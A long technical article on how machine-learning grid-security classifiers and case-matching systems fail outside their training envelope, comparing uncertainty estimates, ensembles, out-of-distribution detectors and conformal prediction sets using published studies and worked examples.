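Case matching had a lower average error than gradient boosting on the same Slovenian records, at 0.051 seconds against 0.055. That difference is less than half the 0.01-second resolution of the simulated clearing times. Case matching did better in ordinary cases, with a median error less than half as large, but the two were level at the 99th percentile, and gradient boosting had the smaller maximum error. On the 39-bus grid, the best tree-based model that Cerar and colleagues tried had about a quarter of the matching system's error.

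They then removed from the archive every state recorded within three hours before or after the one being matched. The answer rate fell from 73.47% to 41.14%, and the average error on the records that still got an answer rose by 76.7%, to 0.090 seconds. Widening the gap to 48 hours left only 2.43% of records with an answer but did not make the errors much worse, so nearly all of the lost accuracy had come from states recorded within three hours.

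Gradient boosting, retrained without those neighbouring states, got only 8.6% worse, ending at 0.060 seconds. It had apparently learned something general about the grid, while the matching system had mostly been repeating a recent answer. However, a live system would have the last three hours of states, which this test removes. Under the realistic rule that allows all earlier states, matching was slightly better, at 0.053 seconds against 0.056 for gradient boosting, even though gradient boosting also trained on later data.

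Because the system bases its estimates on recent grid states, it can miss a departure from its studied envelope. On a quiet day the grid changes little from one hour to the next, and the estimates are good. After an abrupt change in load or generation that leaves the lines unchanged, the recent states no longer resemble the current one, but the system keeps using them to answer. Weeks of good results are therefore little evidence of how well it performs after such a change.

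### Could distance serve as the missing warning?

An obvious fix is to abstain whenever the nearest stored case is too far away. Whether this would help depends on how well distance ranks the errors, which a risk-coverage curve measures. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) explains that the system sorts its answers by confidence and withholds the least trusted ones. The curve shows the average error of the remaining answers at each level of coverage, or answer rate. If the confidence measure is any good, the error falls as the system answers less.

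Cerar and colleagues condense the curve into one number. If E(c) is the average error when the system gives a share c of its answers, then

nAURC = (1 / (0.5 × E(1))) ∫ E(c) dc, with c running from 0.5 to 1

which stands for the normalised area under the risk-coverage curve. They approximate the integral from six points. If withholding answers makes no difference, E(c) always equals E(1) and the result is 1. If the average error falls in a straight line from 0.050 seconds with every answer given to 0.030 seconds with half of them, its mean over the range is 0.040 and the result is 0.8.

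Even the best answers have some error, so a perfect ranking would score above 0 on this scale. For the Slovenian answers, it would score roughly 0.3, based on the published spread of errors. Cattelan and Silva define a different normalised area, on which a perfect ranking scores 0, so their figures are not comparable with these.

| Measure of support | 39-bus grid | Slovenian grid |
|---|---|---|
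| Spread of clearing times among the matched cases | 0.765 | 0.882 |
| Number of matched cases | 0.905 | 0.926 |
| Total weight before scaling | 0.909 | 0.966 |
| Distance to the nearest case | 1.034 | 0.814 |
| Similarity of the matched cases to each other | 1.047 | 0.972 |

Distance was the best measure on the Slovenian grid, where its ranking was about a quarter of the way from random to perfect, but it failed on the 39-bus grid.

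Distance is the better warning on the Slovenian grid, even though the assumption that similar states have similar outcomes holds far better on the 39-bus grid. The rank correlation between distance and difference in clearing time is 0.141 on the Slovenian grid and 0.837 on the 39-bus grid. The three-hour test suggests why. A very short distance in Slovenia usually means that the matched case is a near-copy from an hour or two earlier, with nearly the same clearing time, and a longer distance means that no such copy exists.

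The synthetic archive has no near-copies, since every state is an independent random draw. The states furthest from the others have extreme loading. Heavily loaded states also have short clearing times, so their estimates may be off by only a few hundredths of a second, and they supply more records than lightly loaded ones. This could push the score just above 1, but that is a guess, and Cerar and colleagues did not test it. In any case, a distance threshold that works on one grid could make the system withhold the more accurate answers on another.

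In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that area scores like this one give too much weight to mistakes made with high confidence. Such a mistake stays in the average at every answer rate and counts for more as fewer answers remain. They propose dividing the total error by the number of all cases, including those withheld. The problem is limited here because the range starts at an answer rate of 50%, so no mistake can count for more than twice what it would if every case were answered. A single score can also hide the fact that two measures' curves cross, so that one is better for withholding 5% of answers and the other for withholding 40%.

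The spread of clearing times is the most promising measure for use on more than one grid, because it scored well below 1 on both grids. But it needs at least two matched cases, and nearly a quarter of the answered Slovenian records have too few matches to calculate every measure in the table. These answers have the least support, so a warning based on spread would be missing where an operator had most reason to want one.

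## Do a model's own uncertainty estimates rise when it is outside its envelope?

A trained classifier has no matched cases whose spread an operator could check, but it gives a probability with every answer. When the grid leaves the studied envelope, that probability often moves away from 0.5, indicating greater confidence.

### Why the probability can be high far from the data

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and converts it to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In the invented grid, p is the probability of "secure". Suppose training produced z = (850 − F)/25 for a wind share of 20%, where F is the corridor flow in megawatts. At 850 MW, on the boundary, p is 0.5. At 800 MW it is 0.88, and at 700 MW it is 0.998.

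Now the flow reverses, and the corridor carries 600 MW from the city to the windy region. No studied point had reverse flow, and a fault could endanger different generators. Given a flow of −600 MW, the classifier calculates z = 58 and returns "secure" with a probability that differs from 1 by less than 10⁻²⁵.

A linear classifier's probability depends on how far a case lies from the decision boundary, and a case far from all the data can also be far from the boundary. A neural network can draw a curved boundary, but it usually converts its score, z, to a probability in the same way, so a z far from zero still gives a probability near 0 or 1. Training pushes z to the correct side of the boundary at the studied points but does little to control it elsewhere. Engineers can rescale the probabilities to match the error rates on held-back cases, but those cases also come from inside the envelope.

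### Comparing several networks

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, often identical networks that start from different random weights. Training forces them towards the same answers at the studied points, but elsewhere their answers may differ. Engineers can measure this with entropy, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5. For M networks with probabilities p₁ to p_M and average p̄, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, split the entropy of the average into two parts:

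H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + D

The sum is the average doubt within each network. It approximates aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data there is. D is the disagreement between the networks, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Three networks on the invented grid might give these results:

| Case | Probabilities of "secure" | Entropy of the average | Average doubt | Disagreement (D) |
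|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 MW, 20% wind: well studied, on the boundary | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 950 MW, 55% wind: unstudied combination | 0.95, 0.63, 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 600 MW in reverse: outside the studied range | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The entropy of the average is the same for the well-studied case and the unstudied combination, and only D distinguishes them. Neither measure detects the reverse flow, because all three networks extrapolate in the same way.

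Dropout can substitute for an ensemble and takes less computation. During training, the program randomly switches off some neurons at each step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on a few of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on, each pass through the network uses different neurons and gives a slightly different answer. The formula above then works with passes in place of networks. Under certain assumptions, this approximates a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value.

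### Distance in a learned feature space

Another approach is to measure distance after the network has processed the inputs. Its last hidden layer turns each case into a list of numbers called features, and an unfamiliar case may produce unusual ones. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, define in a form equivalent to

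d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

where e(x) is the list of features, μ_c is their average over the training cases in class c, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together.

Dividing by the covariance makes d larger for cases that break the usual correlation between features. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9, and each is measured in standard deviations from its average. If both are one standard deviation above average, d is 1.05. If one is above and the other below by the same amount, d is 20. Ordinary distance is the same for both cases.

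The learned features are usually far fewer than the raw measurements, which eases the problem of averaging over thousands of values. But the network learned them to separate secure states from insecure ones, so it may have discarded information that would show a state is outside the studied envelope.

### From credible answers to changed topologies

Grid researchers have used ensembles to flag their own unreliable predictions since at least 2012. *A reliable intelligent system for real-time dynamic security assessment of power systems* (Xu and colleagues, 2012) combined many extreme learning machines, which are small networks with partly random structure that train very quickly. A set of rules marked each combined result as credible or not. Operators could use the credible results directly and send the rest to time-domain simulation. In a test on a 50-machine system, the credible classifications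 were 100% correct. In a separate prediction task on a simplified model of a real grid, the credible results had a very low error. The 100% figure means little without knowing what share of cases the ensemble marked credible, because a system that accepted only the easiest tenth could score as well.

In *A Confidence-Aware Machine Learning Framework for Dynamic Security Assessment*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested a dropout network's uncertainty estimates on grid topologies it had not been trained on. They trained the network on a 68-bus grid with one topology, using 12,000 operating conditions and 22 contingencies. Then they switched off lines to create 44 other topologies and applied the network without retraining. Its F1 score for insecure conditions averaged 0.83 but fell below 0.8 in 13 of the topologies. Mean uncertainty was higher in those 13 (0.172) than in the other 31 (0.154).

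Uncertainty rose where the network did badly, but only by about 12%. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold of 0.16 from experience with the same grid and used it to mark 16 topologies for retraining. Only 13 topologies had a low score, so at least three of the 16 were false alarms. The researchers warn that the measure may not be sensitive enough for individual cases. They calculated it from 2,200 predictions per topology, covering 100 operating conditions for each contingency, whereas an operator with one live state has far fewer predictions to average.

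Zhang and colleagues call their measure epistemic, but they calculate the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes the uncertainty within each pass's prediction. A new topology can therefore raise the measure just by pushing more states close to the stability limit.

Even this weak signal could reduce the simulation needed for retraining. Retraining only the marked topologies, with 30 new conditions per contingency, took 89% less simulation than retraining all 44 with 100. With equal numbers of conditions, the reduction would be 64%. The signal could also prevent retraining that lowers good scores. Two topologies with good scores got worse after retraining on 30 conditions, and one of them fell from 0.92 to 0.84.

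Control rooms usually know which lines are open, so they can also compare topologies directly. Za'ter, Sajadi and Hodge (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment*, condense each topology into a list of singular values, which summarise a matrix of grid data. They compare two lists with

RMSE = √((1/n) Σᵢ (σ₁ᵢ − σ₂ᵢ)²)

and average the result over all topologies in the training set. If the average exceeds 16, they retrain. They found that threshold by trial on the 68-bus grid, where only one of the 22 test topologies was missing from the training data. One unfamiliar topology cannot show how often the rule would miss a harmful change or raise a false alarm. Averaging also creates an odd effect: a topology almost identical to one in the training set can still exceed the threshold if it differs greatly from the others.

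For individual predictions, Za'ter and colleagues replaced Bayesian uncertainty with the average Mahalanobis distance to the 50 nearest training conditions. They measured distance between operating conditions rather than between learned features. They tested the classifier and the topology index, but their tests don't show how well this distance predicts errors.

### A hundred networks and two thresholds

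Ensembles look much better in Humblot-Renaux, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Stability Analysis of IBR-dominated Power System with Neural Networks*. They studied inverters, the electronic converters that connect wind and solar plants to the grid. For one inverter, the inputs were its voltage, active power and reactive power. For two, there were five inputs. They averaged the outputs of 10 or 100 small networks and applied two thresholds:

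1. On a validation set, find the highest lower threshold at which no stable case falls below it.
2. Find the lowest upper threshold at which every case above it is stable.
3. If fewer than 20% of the validation cases fall between the two, raise the upper threshold until 20% do.
4. In use, answer "unstable" below the lower threshold and "stable" above the upper one, and send everything between them to simulation.

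The rule is deliberately lopsided because engineers will investigate an "unstable" answer anyway, but nobody will recheck a false "stable" one. The table shows averages over 30 runs for each system.

| Method | One inverter: "stable" answers correct | One inverter: cases rejected | Two inverters: "stable" answers correct | Two inverters: cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, single threshold | 95.1% | 0% | 98.1% | 0% |
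| 100 networks, single threshold | 99.2% | 0% | 99.2% | 0% |
| One network, two thresholds | 99.96% | 27.3% | 96.9% | 28.7% |
| 100 networks, two thresholds | 100% | 21.2% | 100% | 20.1% |

The large ensemble with two thresholds left no false "stable" answers and rejected about a fifth of cases. At that rate, assessing 10,000 states of the two-inverter system would take 4.5 hours instead of 22.6. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also reproduced two unstable cases in hardware. A single network had classified them as stable with probabilities of 0.978 and 0.999, while the ensemble's averages of 0.324 and 0.783 fell between its thresholds.

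These strong results come from inside the envelope. For one inverter, the test set had more than three million points that were absent from training, but they only sampled the same ranges of voltage and power more finely. For two inverters, the test points were a random share of the original data. Both hardware cases were very close to the stability limit, so the ensemble was good at recognising states where a small error would change the answer, like the 850 MW case on the invented grid. The study did not test a voltage or power outside the sampled ranges, and it kept the strength of the surrounding grid constant. If that grid weakened, the networks would get the same inputs and return the same probabilities.

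### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Machine-learning researchers call the task of recognizing unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution detection. Li and colleagues argue that the usual methods are fundamentally unsuited to it. A classifier's probability measures doubt about which known label to assign, and a feature distance measures how unusual the features are. Neither measures how likely it is that a case came from somewhere other than the training data.

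In one experiment, a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart was shown dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, because nothing in the training had required the network to separate the two. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar case ranks as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. A grid classifier could fail in the same way if every training state had all lines in service, because its training would not have required it to learn features that reveal an open line.

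Even where the features contain a signal, a detector may miss it. In large image classifiers, Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful combinations of features. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those combinations, and the best choice for one set of images made detection worse on others.

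Scores based on a classifier's outputs also did poorly. Across 14 image models, with thresholds set to flag 5% of familiar images, the scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. For a text classifier that was 96.3% accurate on its own task, they missed more than 90% of cases from two other datasets.

Li and colleagues' objection to ensembles is more theoretical. With enough training data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its weights, and its epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, even on unfamiliar cases, so that uncertainty cannot be a measure of unfamiliarity. In a small experiment on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar cases got worse as the training set grew. However, they varied only the network's last layer and kept its features fixed. Full networks have many more ways to fit the same data, so separately trained ones might still disagree outside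 the envelope no matter how much data they are trained on. The argument shows that such disagreement is not guaranteed, but it does not show that the disagreement is useless.

The textbook-style *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view, calling model uncertainty the "premier method" for this task because it directly measures the model's knowledge about a specific prediction. On this account, epistemic uncertainty should be low inside the training set and high outside it. A good estimate would behave this way, but the reverse-flow example shows that a real one may not.

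A model trained to recognise some departures can still miss others. Li and colleagues gave a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines an extra "unfamiliar" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Engineers could add a class of simulated line outages to a grid classifier, but if they can simulate a departure, they can usually also label it and bring it inside the envelope.

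### What newer tests found

Evidence from late 2026 still favours ensembles for detecting some departures. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on one image-recognition network. Ensembles clearly beat a single model at detecting images very unlike the training data, but a single model was highly competitive at deciding which familiar images to leave unanswered. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that disagreement, the D in the formula, was the most reliable of the measures it compared for separating familiar from unfamiliar images, though its advantage can depend on the kind of change.

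Hospital records resemble grid measurements more closely than photographs do. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested a five-member ensemble on patient records with 44 features each, treating intensive-care patients as familiar cases and newborns as unfamiliar ones. Disagreement among the ensemble's members had an AUROC of 0.752, which means it was higher for a randomly chosen newborn than for a randomly chosen intensive-care patient only about three times in four, even though the two groups differ in obvious ways.

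The uncertainty score that best detects departures from the envelope can be poor at finding errors. In simulations by Bernardino and Aparicio, reviewers could check only 10% of an ensemble's decisions. Ranking decisions by disagreement alone caught a share of the errors 13 to 65 percentage points lower than ranking them by the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. A grid operator with limited time for referrals would have to decide whether detecting departures or finding errors matters more, or reserve some time for each.

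Feature distances give equally mixed results. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports high AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance and other detectors on standard small-image tests. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of one network that differed only in their training. As accuracy on familiar images rose, detection first improved and then declined, and methods based on richer features were steadier than those using only the output. An engineer who retrains a policy to make it more accurate therefore has to retest its detector.

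*MOOD* (2026) investigated the cause of failures in models that predict material properties. In three of five tasks, even a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples could not use the features to tell them apart better than chance, so no distance measured on those features could have worked. In the other two tasks, the features held a weak signal that the detectors mostly missed.

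Some reported failures come from errors in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326 to a supposedly unfamiliar class of documents that had been in the training data. Removing the class and retraining raised the score to 0.911. Balachandran calls this complementary to the argument by Li and colleagues, since in 19 corrected tests a classifier trained on unfamiliar examples still found signals that ordinary detectors missed.

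How easily a change can be detected is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. *CURE-OOD* (2026) compared the two across 16 combinations of a medical prediction task and a change in how the data were acquired. For one detector designed for such predictions, the rank correlation between detectability and lost accuracy was only 0.05.

The clearest support for the "wrong question" argument comes from a study of brain recordings. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) altered recordings in controlled ways, such as changing the sampling rate or swapping channels. Detectors based on the classifier were mostly near chance at detecting the altered recordings. SITN, a detector they had helped develop, reached AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.998. It uses a generative model that learns what ordinary recordings look like without using their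 labels. They then used each detector to decide when the classifier should abstain, first on ordinary recordings and then on an equal mixture of ordinary and altered ones.

| Check before answering | Ordinary: answer rate | Ordinary: accuracy | Mixture: answer rate | Mixture: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Classifier's own probability | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
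| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The classifier's probability helped identify difficult ordinary recordings but hardly helped with altered ones, while SITN did the reverse. But generative models don't always detect altered recordings. When Bomatter and Gouk used the raw likelihood from the same model as the score, strongly smoothed recordings nearly always scored as more ordinary than the originals (AUROC 0.016). Li and colleagues had warned of this kind of failure.

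The same pairing would suit the invented grid. A model of ordinary flow and wind values could flag the reverse flow, and an ensemble could flag the state at 850 MW. Engineers would still have to choose a threshold for each, which conformal methods make more rigorous. Neither check would detect the altered protection setting, because it leaves flow and wind unchanged.

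## What does a conformal prediction set guarantee when conditions change?

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets engineers choose a policy's conformal coverage in advance. With 90% coverage, for example, a prediction set has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct answer. This guarantee holds for any policy, though a poor one gets large sets. It depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the reference cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Leaving the studied envelope usually breaks that assumption, and the chosen coverage is then no longer guaranteed.

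### Ninety-nine calibration cases

Suppose a policy on the invented grid estimates critical clearing times. Engineers fully simulate 99 calibration cases that they did not use for training. For each case, they calculate a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual the case looks compared with reference cases. Here the score is the absolute difference between the estimated and simulated clearing times.

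The live case also has a score, but finding it requires a simulation. If all 100 cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the live score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which happens exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. If that calibration score is 0.03 seconds and the policy estimates 0.18 seconds, the set runs from 0.15 to 0.21 seconds.

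With n calibration cases and an error level α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible outcome. At a 10% error level, this happens with fewer than nine calibration cases. The method's name is split conformal prediction, because engineers split their data into a training part and a calibration part.

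The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, and they will use only one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show how much coverage varies between calibration sets when the cases are independent draws from the same source. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around 90%, so an unlucky draw could leave a policy at 85% coverage until somebody recalibrates it. With 9,999 cases, the standard deviation is 0.3 points.

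If engineers split an archive at random into calibration and test cases, the two sets are exchangeable, and coverage on the test cases will be close to the target however good or bad the policy is. Live cases all come after the archive, though, so good coverage in this test is hardly any evidence about coverage next season.

### Four possible answers from a secure/insecure classifier

For a classifier, a common score is 1 minus the probability that it gave to the true label. The set then contains each label whose score is no larger than the threshold. A fairly inaccurate classifier might have a threshold of 0.70, and a very accurate one a threshold of 0.20:

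| Probability of "secure" | Set at a threshold of 0.70 | Set at a threshold of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | "Secure" | "Secure" |
| 0.55 | Both labels | Neither label |
| 0.10 | "Insecure" | "Insecure" |

An operator can treat a one-label set as an answer. A set with both labels always contains the correct one but doesn't help the operator choose between them, so the case should go to full simulation. An empty set is always wrong, since the state must be either secure or insecure.

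Prediction sets can be empty simply because the chosen error level is higher than the classifier's own error rate. Suppose a classifier is right 98% of the time and the engineers choose a 10% error level. With 99 calibration cases and no ties, its sets miss the true label 10% of the time on average. Sets containing a single wrong label account for at most 2 of those 10 percentage points, so at least 8% of the sets must be empty. A lower error level would remove most of the empty sets.

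With this score, an empty set means only that the classifier's confidence is lower than usual, not that the case resembles nothing in the archive. The reversed flow of 600 MW would get a set containing only "secure" at nearly any threshold, because the logistic classifier gave "secure" a probability of almost exactly 1.

### An average that can hide every insecure state

Suppose that 5% of the invented grid's states are insecure, and that a useless classifier gives every state a 0.99 probability of being secure. The score is 0.01 for each secure calibration case and 0.99 for each insecure one. About 94 of the 99 calibration cases are secure, so the 90th smallest score is 0.01, and every set contains only "secure". The sets are right for 95% of states, more than the 90% the engineers asked for, but they are wrong for every insecure state.

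Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each class separately. To decide whether "insecure" belongs in the set, they compare its score with a threshold calculated only from insecure calibration cases. The set then includes "insecure" for at least 90% of the states that are insecure. For the useless classifier, the new threshold is 0.99, so every set includes "insecure" and every state goes to full simulation. This is a lot of work for the operator, but it is the right response when a classifier can't distinguish secure states from insecure ones.

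Class-wise calibration needs enough cases of the rare class, which here is insecure states. The minimum is nine cases at a 10% error level and 99 at a 1% level. If 5% of states are insecure, finding 99 of them takes about 2,000 representative simulations. Sampling near the stability boundary would find insecure states faster, but they would not be exchangeable with those that occur in operation.

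The same idea works for any groups that engineers can recognise from the inputs, such as topologies. In the version Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, a group with no calibration cases gets an infinite threshold, so its prediction set contains every possible output. The policy would effectively abstain on an unfamiliar topology, which is what an operator needs. But only 53 of the 1,785 topologies in the Slovenian archive occur in ten or more states, so nearly all would have too few cases for a useful set.

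An operator wants 90% coverage for the exact state the grid is in now. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that, when the inputs vary continuously, any method that guaranteed this without assumptions about the data's distribution would have to return intervals of infinite expected length. Roughly, this is because no calibration case has exactly the same measurements as the live one, so the data alone cannot rule out a different outcome there. Engineers can assume that similar states have similar outcomes, but the coverage then depends on that assumption, which is weakest near a stability limit.

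### Reweighting the calibration cases

If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. Tibshirani and colleagues worked this out for covariate shift, where some inputs become more or less common but the same input still leads to the same outcomes. The method needs the density ratio w(x), which says how many times as common the input x is in operation as in the calibration data. A calibration case xᵢ then has the share

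pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

where x is the live case. The live case has a share too, w(x) divided by the same sum, and the method places it at an infinite score because its true score is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares add up to 90%.

Suppose that 79 of the 99 calibration cases have light flow on the corridor and 20 have heavy flow. A new wind farm then makes light flow half as common and heavy flow three times as common. For a live case with light flow, each light-flow calibration case gets 0.5% of the total weight and each heavy-flow case gets 3%. Concentrating the weight on fewer cases makes the threshold less certain. A common formula for the effective number of cases, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 50 for these 99.

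Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% target. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases under unchanged conditions. When they resampled the test cases to make some conditions more common, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting raised it to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with an estimated ratio. But the resampled cases came from the same pool of measurements as the calibration cases, so the test didn't include conditions absent from the data.

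With the true ratio, the method would handle such conditions well. If the calibration weights average 1, the live case's share of the total weight passes 10% once w(x) is above 11. The calibration scores then carry less than 90% of the weight, so the threshold is infinite and the set includes every outcome. For a condition that never occurs in the calibration data, the ratio is infinite. The formal guarantee excludes that situation, but the infinite weight still gives the right result, a set containing every outcome.

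Engineers rarely know the ratio. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) calls knowing it the key assumption behind the method. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated it by training a second classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If that classifier gives a probability p̂ that an input is new, the estimated weight is p̂/(1 − p̂).

This estimate can fail when the policy is outside its envelope. Suppose flows on the corridor have risen, and a logistic regression fits the change with w(F) = e^((F − 600)/200), where F is the flow in megawatts. A flow of 800 MW gets a weight of 2.7. A reversed flow of 600 MW (F = −600), which never occurred in the calibration data, gets a weight of 0.0025. The true ratio for the reversed flow is infinite, but the estimate makes it look far less unusual than an ordinary flow, so the set stays as narrow as before.

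Random forests, which combine many decision trees, revealed a different problem in the wing test. They sometimes gave a new case a probability of exactly 1, and so an infinite weight. To avoid numerical trouble, Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the weight at 99. With 99 calibration cases of average weight 1, a capped case still has a share of 50%, and its set includes everything. With 10,000 calibration cases, its share is only 1%, and it gets an ordinary-looking set. So collecting more calibration data can remove the abstention.

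*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio for a classifier of system trajectories by dividing a case's distance to its kth nearest training case by its distance to its kth nearest operational case, then raising the result to the power of the number of dimensions. It then rescales and caps the weights. This makes sense where both datasets have cases nearby. But in two dimensions, a live case 10 units from the training data and 9.5 units from the operational data gets a raw weight of only 1.1, even though neither dataset contains anything like it.

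Weighting the inputs cannot correct for the altered protection setting. The setting changes the outcomes for given inputs but not the distribution of inputs, so every weight stays at 1. By definition, covariate shift leaves the distribution of outcomes for given inputs unchanged, so this change is not a covariate shift.

### Adjusting the error level after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference avoids assumptions about how conditions change by learning from its misses. After each case, it updates the error level that it uses for the next one:

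αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a small step size, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. A correct set raises the level by 0.1 points.

Once the level reaches zero, the set includes everything and can't miss, so the level never falls much below zero. If the level starts at 10%, adding up its steps therefore guarantees fewer than 0.1T + 11 misses in T cases. In 1,000 cases there can be at most 110 misses, whatever happens to the grid.

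This limits the total number of misses, but they can still cluster when conditions change. Suppose a departure begins when the level is 10%, with 99 calibration cases. The sets could miss 11 times in a row before they include everything. At one simulation every half-hour, that takes five and a half hours, far too long for a collapse as fast as the Iberian one. If the departure ends after those 11 misses, the method needs about 100 correct sets to return to its normal level, and the operator gets unnecessarily large sets in the meantime.

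Adaptive inference also needs the true outcome of every case soon after the prediction. It suits wind forecasting, because the actual production is known a few minutes later. A security policy would need full simulations even for states it labels secure. If engineers simulate only the states labeled insecure, adaptive inference gets no feedback on the insecure states that the policy missed.

### Allowing for a bounded change

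Engineers who can't estimate a change may still be able to bound it. If no condition is more than B times as common in operation as in calibration, and outcomes depend on conditions in the same way, then prediction sets calibrated at error level α have an average error rate of at most Bα in operation. For example, if B = 2 and α = 5%, the average error rate is at most 10%.

A limit that is safe for the worst condition can require much more calibration data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) considers a small region that becomes 21 times as common while everything else hardly changes. Scaling a bound by this largest ratio has the same effect as making the calibration set 21 times smaller, although only about 1% of the new cases fall in the region. With the simple rule above, keeping the error rate at 10% would mean calibrating at 0.48%,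 which takes at least 209 cases. For conditions absent from the calibration data, no finite B is large enough.

A limit on the share of departures can bound the overall error rate even when the conditions are new. Suppose that at most 5% of live cases are departures, that the policy is wrong on all of them, and that the rest are like the calibration cases. At a 10% error level, the overall error rate can rise to at most 14.5%, and calibrating at about 5% would bring it back to 10%. This bound applies to the average error rate, which may be enough for planning costs over a year, but it gives an operator no protection during a departure. Engineers would also have to know how common departures are before they had a reliable way to detect them.

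### What the grid tests measured

The clearest use of conformal methods in grid operation so far is deciding how much uncertainty to plan for. In *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026) schedule generation and reserves 15 minutes ahead, before wind production is known. Their program finds the cheapest schedule that works for every level of wind production in a prediction set. A larger set usually makes the schedule safer and more expensive.

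The obvious approach is to choose a set that contains the actual wind production 95% of the time. But a schedule often copes with production outside the set as well, so this buys more safety than the operator asked for. Stratigakos and colleagues instead calibrate the set's size against failures of the schedule:

1. For about 1,500 calibration cases, they solve the scheduling problem at 40 different set sizes and record whether the actual wind would have broken a reserve or line limit.
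2. If a case fails at one size, they count it as failing at every smaller size too. They need this correction because a larger set changes the whole schedule and can cause a failure that a smaller set avoided.
3. They choose the smallest size at which the share of failures is no more than ε − (1 − ε)/n, where ε is the tolerated failure rate. For ε = 5% and 1,500 cases, that allows 74 failures.

On a 73-bus grid with four wind farms, sets shaped like ellipsoids gave these results for a 95% target:

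| What the set size was calibrated against | Wind production inside the set | All limits respected | Average cost per 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind production outside the set | 95.70% | 95.95% | $47,910 |
| Failures of the schedule | 88.88% | 94.41% | $44,810 |

The second method cost 6.5% less but fell slightly short of the target. It also missed a 90% target, at 89.92%. A differently shaped set met every target at a slightly higher cost.

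Stratigakos and colleagues did not deliberately change the conditions, but they tested on dates from the first five months of 2020, later than those they calibrated on. Their figures suggest that exchangeability failed anyway. On the 73-bus grid, sets calibrated to contain the wind production 70% of the time contained it 76% to 80% of the time. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap with 1,500 independent calibration cases, though readings taken 15 minutes apart are far from independent. Wind power was probably easier to predict in the later period. If it had been harder to predict, the operator would have had less protection than planned. Stratigakos and colleagues recommend recalibrating periodically.

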